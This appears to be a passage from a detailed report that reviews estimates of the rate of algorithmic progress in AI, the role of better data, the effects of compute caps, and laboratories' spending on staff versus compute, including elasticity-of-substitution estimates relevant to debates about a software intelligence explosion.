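Returns to inference also appear to fall quickly on difficult research problems. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment from July 2026 in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which people had already competed. The agents found improvements cheaply at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1 percent gain in speed, but their returns diminished much more slowly. On a task like this, a developer could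 not make up for a weaker model simply by paying for more inference.

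## Measurements of algorithmic progress: how fast the compute requirement falls

The chips and money that a target requires depend heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. Many of the calculations above used the estimate of 3.5-fold a year that Whitfill and colleagues derived from time horizons, but the best-known estimates range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year.

Any fixed ratio of compute to capability goes out of date at this rate. Suppose a score takes 10^25 FLOP today. After two years, it would take 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP if progress is threefold per year, or 10^23 FLOP if progress is tenfold per year. A planner still using the old ratio would order 9 or 100 times as much compute as needed, respectively.

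### Fits to the loss of past models

In an early measurement, Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, reimplemented later models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. That is about 1.7-fold a year. They thought this figure might greatly understate overall progress, because researchers can start measuring only once some model has reached the target, and older methods might have needed an astronomical amount of compute to reach it.

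Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used a statistical fit instead of retraining old models. They gathered more than 200 results for language models published between 2012 and 2023, with each model's size, amount of training data and loss on standard texts. They then took the Chinchilla formula and replaced parameters (N) and tokens (D) with effective amounts that grow with the date of publication:

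effective parameters = N × e^(a × years)

effective tokens = D × e^(b × years)

A fitting program finds the values of a, b and the formula's other constants that bring the predicted losses closest to the real ones. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so if the parameters needed for a given loss halve every 24 months and the tokens halve every 12, the compute needed halves every 8 months.

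"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates, in its preferred model, that the compute requirement halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, with an interval from 1.8 to 6.3, and most forecasters round it to 3. According to Epoch AI, a later calculation on updated data gave a wider interval, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

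The uncertainty is large partly because algorithms and compute grew together, as they did in the comparisons of released models. The fit assumes that all laboratories had equally good algorithms at any given date, which Parker Whitfill has argued could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. It also counts any reduction in compute from cleaning the training text as algorithmic progress.

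### Fits to benchmark scores

Loss on a standard text is a narrow measure of capability. In the 2025 benchmark study behind the ECI, Ho and colleagues started from the slopes within the three Llama families. They subtracted the effect of compute from the gains of models at the frontier and attributed the rest to algorithms:

yearly fall in required compute = e^(yearly gain not explained by compute ÷ slope)

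With the average slope of 0.168 per unit of log compute, frontier models gained 0.297 a year beyond what compute explained, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year. A shallower slope raises this estimate because more of the past gain is attributed to algorithms and each point of that gain equals more compute. The Llama 2 slope gives fourfold progress a year, while the shallower Llama 3.1 slope gives twentyfold. With statistical error included, the range is from 1 (no progress) to 50.

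Neither fit properly covers post-training, which includes the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, because developers publish little about the compute it takes. Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year does include post-training, but it is a judgement based on the whole literature rather than a single fit. Epoch AI also compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 OpenAI model that took the same amount of training compute and does much better on the MMLU exam. This simple comparison suggests a rate of only twofold to fivefold a year.

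*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses two similar estimates of the yearly rate of algorithmic progress. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold, and researchers derived a threefold rate from the prices of open models. These estimates do not necessarily support each other, because Amodei's figure concerns training, while the prices reflect the cost of running a model.

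### Catching up with an existing model

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. The analysis measures how fast the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each of twelve score levels on an index of ten benchmarks, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. The median slope is a 16-fold reduction a year, and an average using weights the analyst chose is 57-fold.

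Each line is based on two to eight models, and the rates for individual levels range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. In the online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic objected that developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and that reasoning models shift compute from training to inference. Both effects would make the compute requirement appear to fall faster than it does. The critic also suspected that two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, explained the result. Excluding them lowers the average to 44-fold but doesn't change the median. Overall, MIRI expects a 20-fold fall over the next year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

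Catching up takes less compute than advancing the frontier, partly because a developer can train a small model on the output of a large one, a method called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the capabilities of an earlier model, BERT, and took 3 percent of the training compute. DistilBERT also depended on the compute used to train BERT, which the 3 percent excludes.

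### What each rate implies for a compute budget

Suppose a target needs ten times today's effective compute within a year, which is slightly less than a gain of 10 ECI points would need at the average slope within the Llama families. Dividing 10 by the yearly rate of algorithmic progress gives the physical training compute needed, as a multiple of today's.

| Source of the rate | What it measures | Yearly rate | Range | Training compute needed, relative to today |
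|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on standard texts, pre-training only | 3× | 1.8× to 6.3× | 3.3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark scores at the frontier | 6× | 1× to 50× | 1.7× |
| Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× | 1× |
| MIRI, median | Catching up with existing models | 16× | 2× to 30,000× for single levels | 0.6× |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catching up with existing models | 60× | 2× to 30,000× for single levels | 0.2× |

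If chip prices stay the same, a developer whose last training run cost $100 million would have to spend $330 million at a rate of 3, $170 million at 6 and $100 million at 10. At the ends of Epoch AI's interval, the developer would have to spend $500 million and $20 million.

The catch-up rates apply only if another developer has already reached the target. A laboratory at the frontier has no stronger model to distil, so it should plan with a frontier rate. A company that wants to match last year's best model can reasonably plan with a catch-up rate, but it should allow for more inference compute if its model generates long chains of reasoning.

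### Gains that depend on scale

All the rates in the table assume that proportional savings do not depend on scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with old and new methods. Extrapolating the 2024 fit's trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total saving of about 22,000-fold, and they wanted to know which innovations had produced it.

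One set of experiments, known as ablations, changed a single component at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The components tested were activation functions (the calculation inside each artificial neuron), ways of encoding word order, normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside the model in a stable range), learning-rate schedules and optimisers (the rules for adjusting parameters). Most of these changes cut the compute requirement by less than a factor of two. Multiplying all the separate savings, including the one from a new architecture, gives a 21.7-fold reduction, but the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold reduction. A planner who multiplied published savings from separate papers would overestimate the total saving in the same way.

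The new architecture was the Transformer, introduced in 2017. Before then, many language models were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process a text one token after another, whereas a Transformer processes all the tokens of a passage at once. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at sizes up to 29 million parameters, along with "retro" Transformers that lacked the main improvements made since 2017. The retro and modern Transformers improved with compute at nearly the same rate, so the later improvements save a constant proportion of compute. The LSTMs improved more slowly. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match a weak Transformer and 29 times as much to match a better one.

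They found one other innovation whose value depends on scale, the change from Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule, because the two rules diverge as models get larger.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to Transformers cuts the compute requirement 352-fold, the Chinchilla rule cuts it 3.7-fold and everything else cuts it 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The first two innovations, whose benefits depend on scale, account for 88 percent of the total, measured in logarithms. At 10^16 FLOP, all the algorithmic progress since 2012 might cut the requirement only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to better hardware over ten years.

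The 2024 fit by Ho and colleagues gave a very different figure for the Transformer, a compute saving of about 7-fold (interval 3-fold to 46-fold). They estimated that it accounts for about 20 percent of all algorithmic progress. Their formula lets the Transformer lower the loss by a fixed proportion but gives it the same slope as older architectures, so any growing advantage appears as general progress over time.

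### Progress without new inventions

If an algorithm's compute savings grow with scale, algorithms can seem to improve even when nobody invents anything. For example, an architecture might cut the compute requirement 10-fold at 10^16 FLOP, with the saving doubling for each tenfold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute for notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year, or tenfold every 1.6 years. A developer who kept up with that growth would see efficiency rise 1.5-fold a year, while one who stayed at 10^16 FLOP would see no progress.

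The measured rate then depends on which older algorithm researchers compare against. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models, Transformers that use only part of their parameters for each token. If developers train these models with more compute each year, their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by 63 percent a year, but their efficiency relative to ordinary Transformers stays at twofold, a growth rate of zero.

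For a planner, the distinction matters most when compute grows at an unusual pace. The next table is based on past growth of 4.1-fold a year in training compute and threefold a year in efficiency. In one column, efficiency keeps improving threefold a year however much the developer spends. In the other, all the past improvement came from larger scale, so efficiency rises as compute to the power 0.78 and effective compute as compute to the power 1.78.

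| Effective compute needed within a year | Training compute needed if progress comes with time | Training compute needed if progress comes with scale |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1× | 1.9× |
| 10× | 3.3× | 3.6× |
| 100× | 33× | 13× |

The two explanations give almost the same answer for a tenfold target, because the increase in compute it requires is close to the usual growth. For the same reason, it is also hard to distinguish them using past data. But if a developer holds compute fixed and waits for better algorithms, they reach the threefold target under one explanation and make no progress under the other.

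The experiments do not establish that scale explains most of the past gain. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the figures for 2023 extrapolate by about five orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent years learning to train large Transformers but have done little comparable work on LSTMs, which might do better with equal effort. Even taken at face value, the 3,360-fold total is smaller than 22,000-fold by a factor of 6.5. Scale also explains the most recent gains poorly. Epoch AI notes that capabilities have lately improved without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely cause.

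### How much of the progress is better data

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the gains credited to algorithms come from better training data. Developers once trained on barely filtered web pages but now use heavily processed text, much of it generated by other models, and pay specialist data companies large sums. Millidge accepts that algorithms have recently begun to contribute more, through reinforcement learning, new architectures and a new optimiser, Muon.

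In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran experiments to separate the effect of better text from that of better training methods. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published training method and a public collection of text, then trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. They measured capability on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the whole period, better text reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better methods reduced it 3.7-fold.

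Multiplying the two savings gives 44-fold, but using the newest text and the newest method together reduced the compute requirement only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han give several reasons why this is far below the usual threefold a year. Their models may have been too small to benefit from some innovations, and they did not test synthetic text or writing by paid experts. They also suspect that careful filtering helps small models more than large ones, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too.

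They add that saving compute may not have been the main value of better methods. Many innovations prevent training from failing when a developer uses more chips, larger models or longer texts. Such an innovation might save no compute in a small run, yet a large run could be impossible without it.

If data explains most of the fall in compute, some of the cost has moved from compute to data. A planner who divides the compute requirement by 3 or 10 each year is assuming that someone will keep paying to filter, write or generate better text. Filtering can improve a fixed archive only so far, and most of the collections that Patel and Han used are selections from a single archive of web pages, Common Crawl.

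### Whether progress would continue if compute were limited

Governments have considered restricting access to chips, and several researchers have asked whether algorithms would keep improving under such limits. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compute-independent innovations, which save a similar proportion of compute at every scale, from compute-dependent ones, which bring large savings in big models but help little or even do harm in small ones.

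One study classed rotary embeddings (a way of encoding word order), layer normalisation and FlashAttention (a faster way to compute attention) as compute-independent innovations. It classed the Transformer, mixture-of-experts models and sparse attention, which relates each token to only some of the earlier ones, as compute-dependent. From published translation results, it estimated that the Transformer cuts the compute requirement 20- to 50-fold. In the study's own experiments, on small models of two sizes, the compute-independent innovations together cut the requirement up to 3.5-fold, while the compute-dependent ones made the smaller models worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger ones.

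Deciding which algorithmic advances are compute-dependent is partly a matter of judgement. Sanderson and colleagues count mixture-of-experts models as compute-dependent and estimate a compute saving of about sevenfold, whereas Gundlach and colleagues use a constant twofold saving.

Algorithmic research also takes compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. The Transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, FlashAttention 6 × 10^20 and the Chinchilla scaling laws 10^23. Nine of the 36 took almost none. Most of these nine make a calculation more efficient without changing its result, so researchers can test them without training a whole model, although some tests need large clusters of chips.

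Barnett concludes that a limit on compute would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically by itself. About half of the innovations would still have been possible if regulators had capped research projects at either the compute used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, or the capacity of eight Nvidia H100 chips. Researchers under a cap would also save compute by running smaller experiments and stopping unpromising ones sooner.

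But the half that would have survived is mostly older work. Only one of the 15 innovations from before 2022 took more than 10^22 FLOP, while seven of the eight from 2024 did. The compute per innovation grew 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that took almost none. If that continues, the median compute per innovation will reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and a cap at that level might slow progress. The growth fits Jones's equation, in which improvements become harder to find, but researchers may also have used more compute simply because they had more. The catalogue leaves out failed experiments, the work of confirming that an innovation still helps in large models, and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

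Barnett counts every innovation equally, whether it saved 10 percent of compute or a hundredfold. Combining the catalogue with the results of Gundlach and colleagues leads to the less reassuring conclusion that a cap on training runs would have left researchers with the Transformer but much less of its benefit. The Transformer produced by far the largest saving and took among the least compute to develop, and no cap under discussion would have prevented its invention. But most of its saving appears only in training runs hundreds of times larger than all the experiments in the original paper put together.

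A cap could also lead researchers to discard good methods that work only at large scale, if they are limited to small models. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but fail at large scale (cited by Epoch AI).

The case for continued progress is stronger for data than for architectures. Patel and Han report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggested that much past work on training text consists of trying a change and measuring the result, which AI systems could do automatically. Each trial takes compute, but a trial at 10^19 FLOP uses a tiny fraction of what a commercial training run does. Nobody has shown how well improvements found this way carry over to the largest models.

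### Why cheaper capability can increase spending on compute

When better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a target, a developer can reach the target for less money or aim higher for the same money. The economist William Stanley Jevons described a similar choice in 1865, arguing that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, which here is the percentage by which developers increase the effective compute they buy when its price falls by one percent. If efficiency improves by a factor A and the elasticity is η, total physical compute changes by a factor of A^(η − 1).

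When efficiency triples, total compute falls to 58 percent of its earlier level if the elasticity is 0.5, stays the same if it is 1, and increases 1.7-fold if it is 1.5.

The record so far resembles the last case. In the 2024 study, Ho and colleagues estimate that physical training compute grew about a million-fold between 2014 and 2023, while algorithms improved 22,000-fold. If better algorithms had caused all of that growth, the elasticity would have been about 2.4. But chips also became cheaper and investors put more money into AI, so the true elasticity must be lower and could be below 1.

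Demand stays elastic only as long as buyers value further capability. A hospital that needs a model to transcribe notes will spend less once a cheap model does it well, whereas a laboratory competing for the best model on the market will keep wanting more capability. Chips and electricity must also be available, because if the supply is fixed, greater efficiency can raise the price of compute but not the amount in use. Finally, the improvement has to work at the larger scale. Innovations such as the Transformer raise the return on large training runs most, which gives developers a particular reason to expand them.

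Distillation may instead discourage spending on frontier training, because it makes existing models cheaper to copy without making the next advance cheaper. Rivals can match a new model sooner, so its developer has less time to earn back the cost. Total spending could still rise if many more people use the copies, but the growth would come from inference compute, which a forecast based on training runs leaves out.

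## Company accounts and surveys: how much labour and compute AI research needs

The simplest rule for deciding how many researchers to hire for a given compute budget is to keep compute per researcher constant, so a laboratory with eight times the compute needs eight times as many researchers. Company accounts can show whether laboratories have grown this way, and economists have used similar figures to estimate how far researchers and compute can replace each other.

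### What laboratories spend on staff and compute

OpenAI's ratio of compute to staff has not been constant. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 the company's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, so compute per employee rose about 1.6-fold a year. A planner who measured the ratio at the start and assumed it stayed fixed through three years of compute growth would have predicted almost four times as many staff as the company had at the end. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, so OpenAI's staff growth is not unusual.

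If staff keep growing at 65 percent of the rate of compute, measured in logarithms, an eightfold increase in compute goes with 3.9 times the staff, and a 64-fold increase with 15 times. This constant-elasticity model describes how OpenAI grew while chips were getting cheaper and investors were generous, but its research may have required a different mix of staff and compute.

The split of spending between the two inputs depends on what counts as research. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for "research" compute. Under Denain and Wu's wider definition, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute that year, about a tenth of it on final training runs. Salaries understate staff costs, because AI researchers receive much of their pay in shares.

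| What counts as research spending at OpenAI in 2024 | Staff | Compute | Compute share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries and "research" compute | $0.7 billion | $1 billion | 59% |
| Salaries and all R&D compute except final training runs | $0.7 billion | $4.5 billion | 87% |
| Total pay, if salaries are 40% of it, and the same compute | $1.75 billion | $4.5 billion | 72% |

Ho and Whitfill's own adjusted figure, which counts only research staff and includes their shares, is about 75 percent. Cunningham and colleagues cite an older estimate by Cottier and colleagues that researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of developing a model.

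Denain and Wu's figure of roughly 10 percent for final training runs is a share of spending. The share of computing operations is probably higher, because chips stand idle more often during experiments, while researchers wait between runs, fix faults and restart failed jobs. If experiments used the chips half as efficiently as final runs did, final runs would account for about 18 percent of operations.

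Evidence is mixed on whether smaller laboratories use a smaller share of their compute for experiments because they can copy what works for the leaders. MiniMax's final training runs took a larger share of its R&D compute than OpenAI's did, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on a rough estimate for its Hailuo models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that copying ideas is unlikely to make up for a tenfold gap in compute, partly because followers still have to find out for themselves what works.

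The newest accounts are Anthropic's, from the prospectus it published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion of this, up from $1.20 billion. Nobody outside the company can compare that spending with staff costs. Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses.

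### From cost shares to elasticities

Economists care about cost shares because, under certain conditions, an input's share of spending equals its elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1 percent. Suppose a laboratory spends $75 million on compute and $25 million on staff. One percent more compute costs $0.75 million, and one percent more staff costs $0.25 million. If the extra compute adds 0.75 percent to research and the extra staff add 0.25 percent, a million dollars buys 1 percent more research either way, so managers have no reason to shift spending. If each added 0.5 percent instead, a million dollars would buy 0.67 percent more research through compute and 2 percent more through hiring. Managers who wanted the most research for their money would hire until the two returns were equal.

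The result requires constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both inputs doubles research input, and managers who minimise costs. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even if managers fail to minimise costs, cost shares still reflect what they believe each input is worth. But during a shortage, spending may not reflect those beliefs. Anthropic says in its prospectus that customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had, and it links its recent revenue to capacity bought 12 to 18 months ahead. A company that cannot get all the chips it wants spends too little on them, so the compute share understates the elasticity. If it cannot recruit or train people fast enough, the compute share overstates the elasticity.

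Ho and Whitfill use the shares to estimate what each input contributes to algorithmic progress. They set the elasticity of research input with respect to compute at 0.67, the average of 59 and 75 percent. In natural logarithms, compute grew by 1.3 a year and staff by 0.85, so research input grew by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15. Algorithmic efficiency grew by about 1.1 a year, which is a threefold increase. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives 0.96 for λ/β, the long-run ratio in Jones's equation.

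Under the Cobb–Douglas assumption (σ = 1), a laboratory that doubled both its compute and its staff would eventually have algorithmic efficiency 90 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. Doubling compute alone would raise efficiency by 60 percent, and doubling staff alone by 25 percent. The gain from doubling staff would be 30 percent with a compute share of 59 percent, but only 10 percent with a share of 87 percent. The estimated benefit of hiring therefore varies about threefold with the accounting definitions in the table.

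The calculation ignores research done outside the company, such as academic work that OpenAI's staff use. Ho and Whitfill think inputs outside the large laboratories have grown more slowly, so including them would lower the growth of research input and raise the estimated returns.

### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates

A cost share from one year cannot show whether σ equals 1, because a share of 75 percent is possible at any σ above zero. To estimate σ, an economist has to observe how the mix of inputs changes when prices change. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, did this for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If each company chooses the cheapest mix, then:

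ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant

Whitfill and Wu fitted this equation to 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, with a separate constant for each company. They estimated a σ of 2.58, which means that staff and compute can easily replace each other. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 when they allow for errors in the underlying data.

They then considered a possible fault in the equation. Researchers who want to improve a larger model may need larger experiments, so a given amount of compute buys less useful research as models grow. In their second version, the laboratory combines staff with near-frontier experiments, whose number is:

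near-frontier experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute

Here x allows for learning from smaller runs. If researchers can draw reliable conclusions from experiments a thousandth the size of the final run, x is 1,000. The price of one experiment is now the price of compute times the amount of compute the experiment takes. Substituting this into the first equation adds one term:

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + (1 − σ) × ln(training compute) + a constant

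Including training compute as a control variable lowers the estimate of σ from 2.58 to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but with a standard error of 0.18 (0.42 allowing for data errors), the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken at face value, a σ of zero means that a laboratory combines staff and near-frontier experiments in fixed proportions.

Even this result does not support a constant amount of compute per researcher, because the fixed quantity would be near-frontier experiments per researcher. Compute per researcher would have to rise as fast as training compute, which has grown about fivefold a year for leading language models. If a laboratory increased training and research compute eightfold, it could run only as many near-frontier experiments as before and would have no use for more staff, whereas keeping compute per researcher constant would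 mean hiring eight times as many.

### Why one control variable reverses the result

A made-up example shows how the same history can support both answers. Over several years, wages stay the same while the price of compute falls tenfold. A laboratory comes to employ ten times as many people and use 1,000 times as much compute for each of training and research.

Compute per employee has risen 100-fold in response to a tenfold change in relative prices, so the first equation gives a σ of 2. But each near-frontier experiment now uses 1,000 times as much compute at a tenth of the price per unit, so it costs 100 times as much. The laboratory has ten times the staff but runs the same number of experiments, so experiments per employee have fallen tenfold in response to a 100-fold rise in price, which gives a σ of 0.5.

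In both versions, spending on research compute has risen tenfold relative to the wage bill. If a company spends a growing share of its budget on an input that is getting cheaper, it must be able to substitute that input easily for the other one. If the input is getting more expensive, the company must find it hard to replace. The disagreement is therefore about whether the input laboratories buy has become cheaper or more expensive.

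The example also shows how much depends on the growth of research compute. The next table changes only that figure.

| Growth in research compute | σ if the input is compute | σ if the input is near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000-fold | 2 | 0.5 |
| 10,000-fold | 3 | 0 |

Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They applied one ratio to every company in every year, taken from a press report that OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 was one third of its spending on training. Denain and Wu's estimate implies that experiments cost about nine times as much as final training runs, which is nearly 30 times the assumed ratio. If the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, only the constant would change, not σ. If the true ratio changed over the decade, both estimates of σ could be wrong.

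The second estimate depends especially heavily on the assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute. Under that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, and Whitfill and Wu warn that their result could be badly wrong for this reason. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which leaves relative prices to explain only headcount. The estimate of σ is therefore the percentage by which headcount falls when relative wages rise by one percent at a given level of training compute, and it contains no independent information about experiments. The second version explains 98 percent of the variation in the data, compared with 86 percent for the first, but much of the closer fit comes from having training compute on both sides.

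Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with other samples and methods:

| Sample or method | σ for compute | σ for near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to predict each company's wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

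Something else, such as researchers becoming more productive, could have raised both pay and the use of compute. The last row addresses this by using local wages for skilled work, which affect what a laboratory has to pay but should not otherwise affect how it does research.

Whitfill and Wu call the results qualitatively similar, but σ values of 0.89 and 2.58 fall on opposite sides of 1, the boundary between complements and substitutes. The estimate of 0.89 has a standard error of 0.10, so it does not show that staff and compute are complements, but it removes the evidence that they are easy substitutes. The estimate for 2020 onwards is also too uncertain to rule out complements.

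The data have other weaknesses. The headcounts include sales and administrative staff, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips some companies used. When a company released no major model in a year, they reused its training compute figure from the year before.

They do not choose between the two versions. The first uses somewhat better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute should not have changed the estimate of σ. The estimate did change, which is evidence against the first version but not for the second, since both could be wrong.

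### Whether researchers can do without large experiments

Some argue that compute limits AI research because machine learning is experimental. On this view, researchers already have more ideas than they can test, so extra staff only lengthen the queue for chips. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, adds that the algorithmic improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to find and validate.

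A commenter in the online discussion of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* disputes this. The Transformer, mixture-of-experts models and multi-query attention (which saves memory when running a model) all first appeared in experiments of about 10^19 FLOP. That is roughly an hour on one modern chip, or about one ten-millionth of the compute in a frontier training run. Researchers can still use small runs to discover an improvement whose benefit grows with scale, if they can predict that growth. They cannot always predict it, because many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones.

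Tom Davidson makes the fullest case against a strict limit from compute in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Critics had pointed to American factories, where one study found an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.7 between labour and capital. At that value, even unlimited labour could speed up AI research only about sixfold if compute stayed fixed. Davidson thinks a limit below tenfold is implausible. He argues that a laboratory with abundant labour could design better experiments, run smaller ones, stop failing ones early and make all its software more efficient, while a washing machine factory has few comparable options. Some improvements, such as better tools for a model to work with, may need hardly any large experiments.

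He also doubts that estimates from factories apply to the argument about AI. They typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while that argument concerns changes of many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods tend to give a higher σ, because firms have time to reorganise around the input they have most of.

Davidson also argues that when algorithms become twice as efficient, researchers can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability with the same chips. This does not help if researchers need near-frontier experiments, because laboratories normally use better algorithms to train more capable models, and the experiments must then use more capable models too. He answers that algorithmic progress did not slow over the past decade, even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell. That number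 falls by about a third every year at the growth rates cited earlier, which are about 3.3-fold a year for the world's AI chips and fivefold for leading training runs.

Two considerations weaken this evidence. The experiments that matter most may be those of a few leading laboratories, and a laboratory that keeps the same split of compute between training and experiments can keep running the same number of experiments. Staff numbers also rose over the decade, and if σ is above zero, the extra staff could have made up for fewer experiments. Progress without a slowdown is therefore hard to reconcile with strictly fixed proportions across the whole industry, but it is compatible with a σ of 0.7.

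Davidson concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. The table below applies this and the other estimates to a laboratory's research input, which starts at 1. Compute has a weight of two thirds, as in Ho and Whitfill's central estimate, except in the last column, which uses Davidson's assumption that compute and labour have equal weight.

| σ | Source | Half the compute | Ten times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour | Limit at equal weights |
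|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Whitfill and Wu, near-frontier experiments | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.71 | American factories | 0.62 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | Lower end of Davidson's range | 0.62 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 32 |
| 1 | Ho and Whitfill, Cobb–Douglas | 0.63 | 2.2 | None | None |
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, compute | 0.65 | 3.2 | None | None |

Davidson's conclusion is sensitive to the weights. At the lower end of his range for σ, research could speed up 32-fold with equal weights, but only about eightfold if compute has a weight of two thirds. The eightfold figure is below the tenfold limit he considers implausible. He could reply that cost shares are a poor guide to the weights, or that σ must be a little higher.

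The choice of σ matters little to a planner who expects less compute. Halving compute cuts research input by 35 to 38 percent at every value of σ in the table except zero, where the cut is 50 percent. The estimates diverge when labour grows tenfold or more while compute stays fixed. A laboratory could not hire enough people to do this, but it might try to with AI systems.

### What researchers and managers expect

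Managers who run experiments might know how much progress would slow if they lost half their chips. In a September 2026 review of the evidence, Cunningham and colleagues list a survey of managers among the data they would like companies to collect. Managers would estimate how much more progress a team would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Existing surveys cover related questions, and the answers are judgements rather than measurements.

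Davidson reports a small survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times faster. Under the Cobb–Douglas assumption, with a weight of one third on labour, a laboratory would need 216 times as many median researchers to achieve the same increase. If the guess is anywhere near right, headcount is a poor measure of research labour, and an estimate of how many researchers are needed means little unless it specifies how good they are.

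Other surveys ask technical workers how much AI tools raise their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, in which staff reported about 4 times. They think the Anthropic figure is very likely too high. Even if a fourfold gain were accurate and applied to all research labour, it would raise research input only about 1.6-fold under the same Cobb–Douglas assumption, and not at all if experiments and labour combine in fixed proportions.

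### When compute does the work of staff

All the estimates of σ come from years in which people did nearly all the research. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI systems contributed no research labour before 2025. Laboratories now use part of their research compute to run models that write code for their own staff. The accounts record this inference as compute, although it functions as research labour.

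Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 announcement of GPT-5.6, which says that "the share of research compute devoted to internal coding inference grew 100-fold" in six months. The share more than doubled every month on average, and it must have started below 1 percent. This growth cannot last, because at that rate a share of 10 percent would reach 100 percent in about three months. Cunningham and colleagues found no published data on how much laboratories spend on inference for research, and they assume it is still small compared with spending on staff and experiments.

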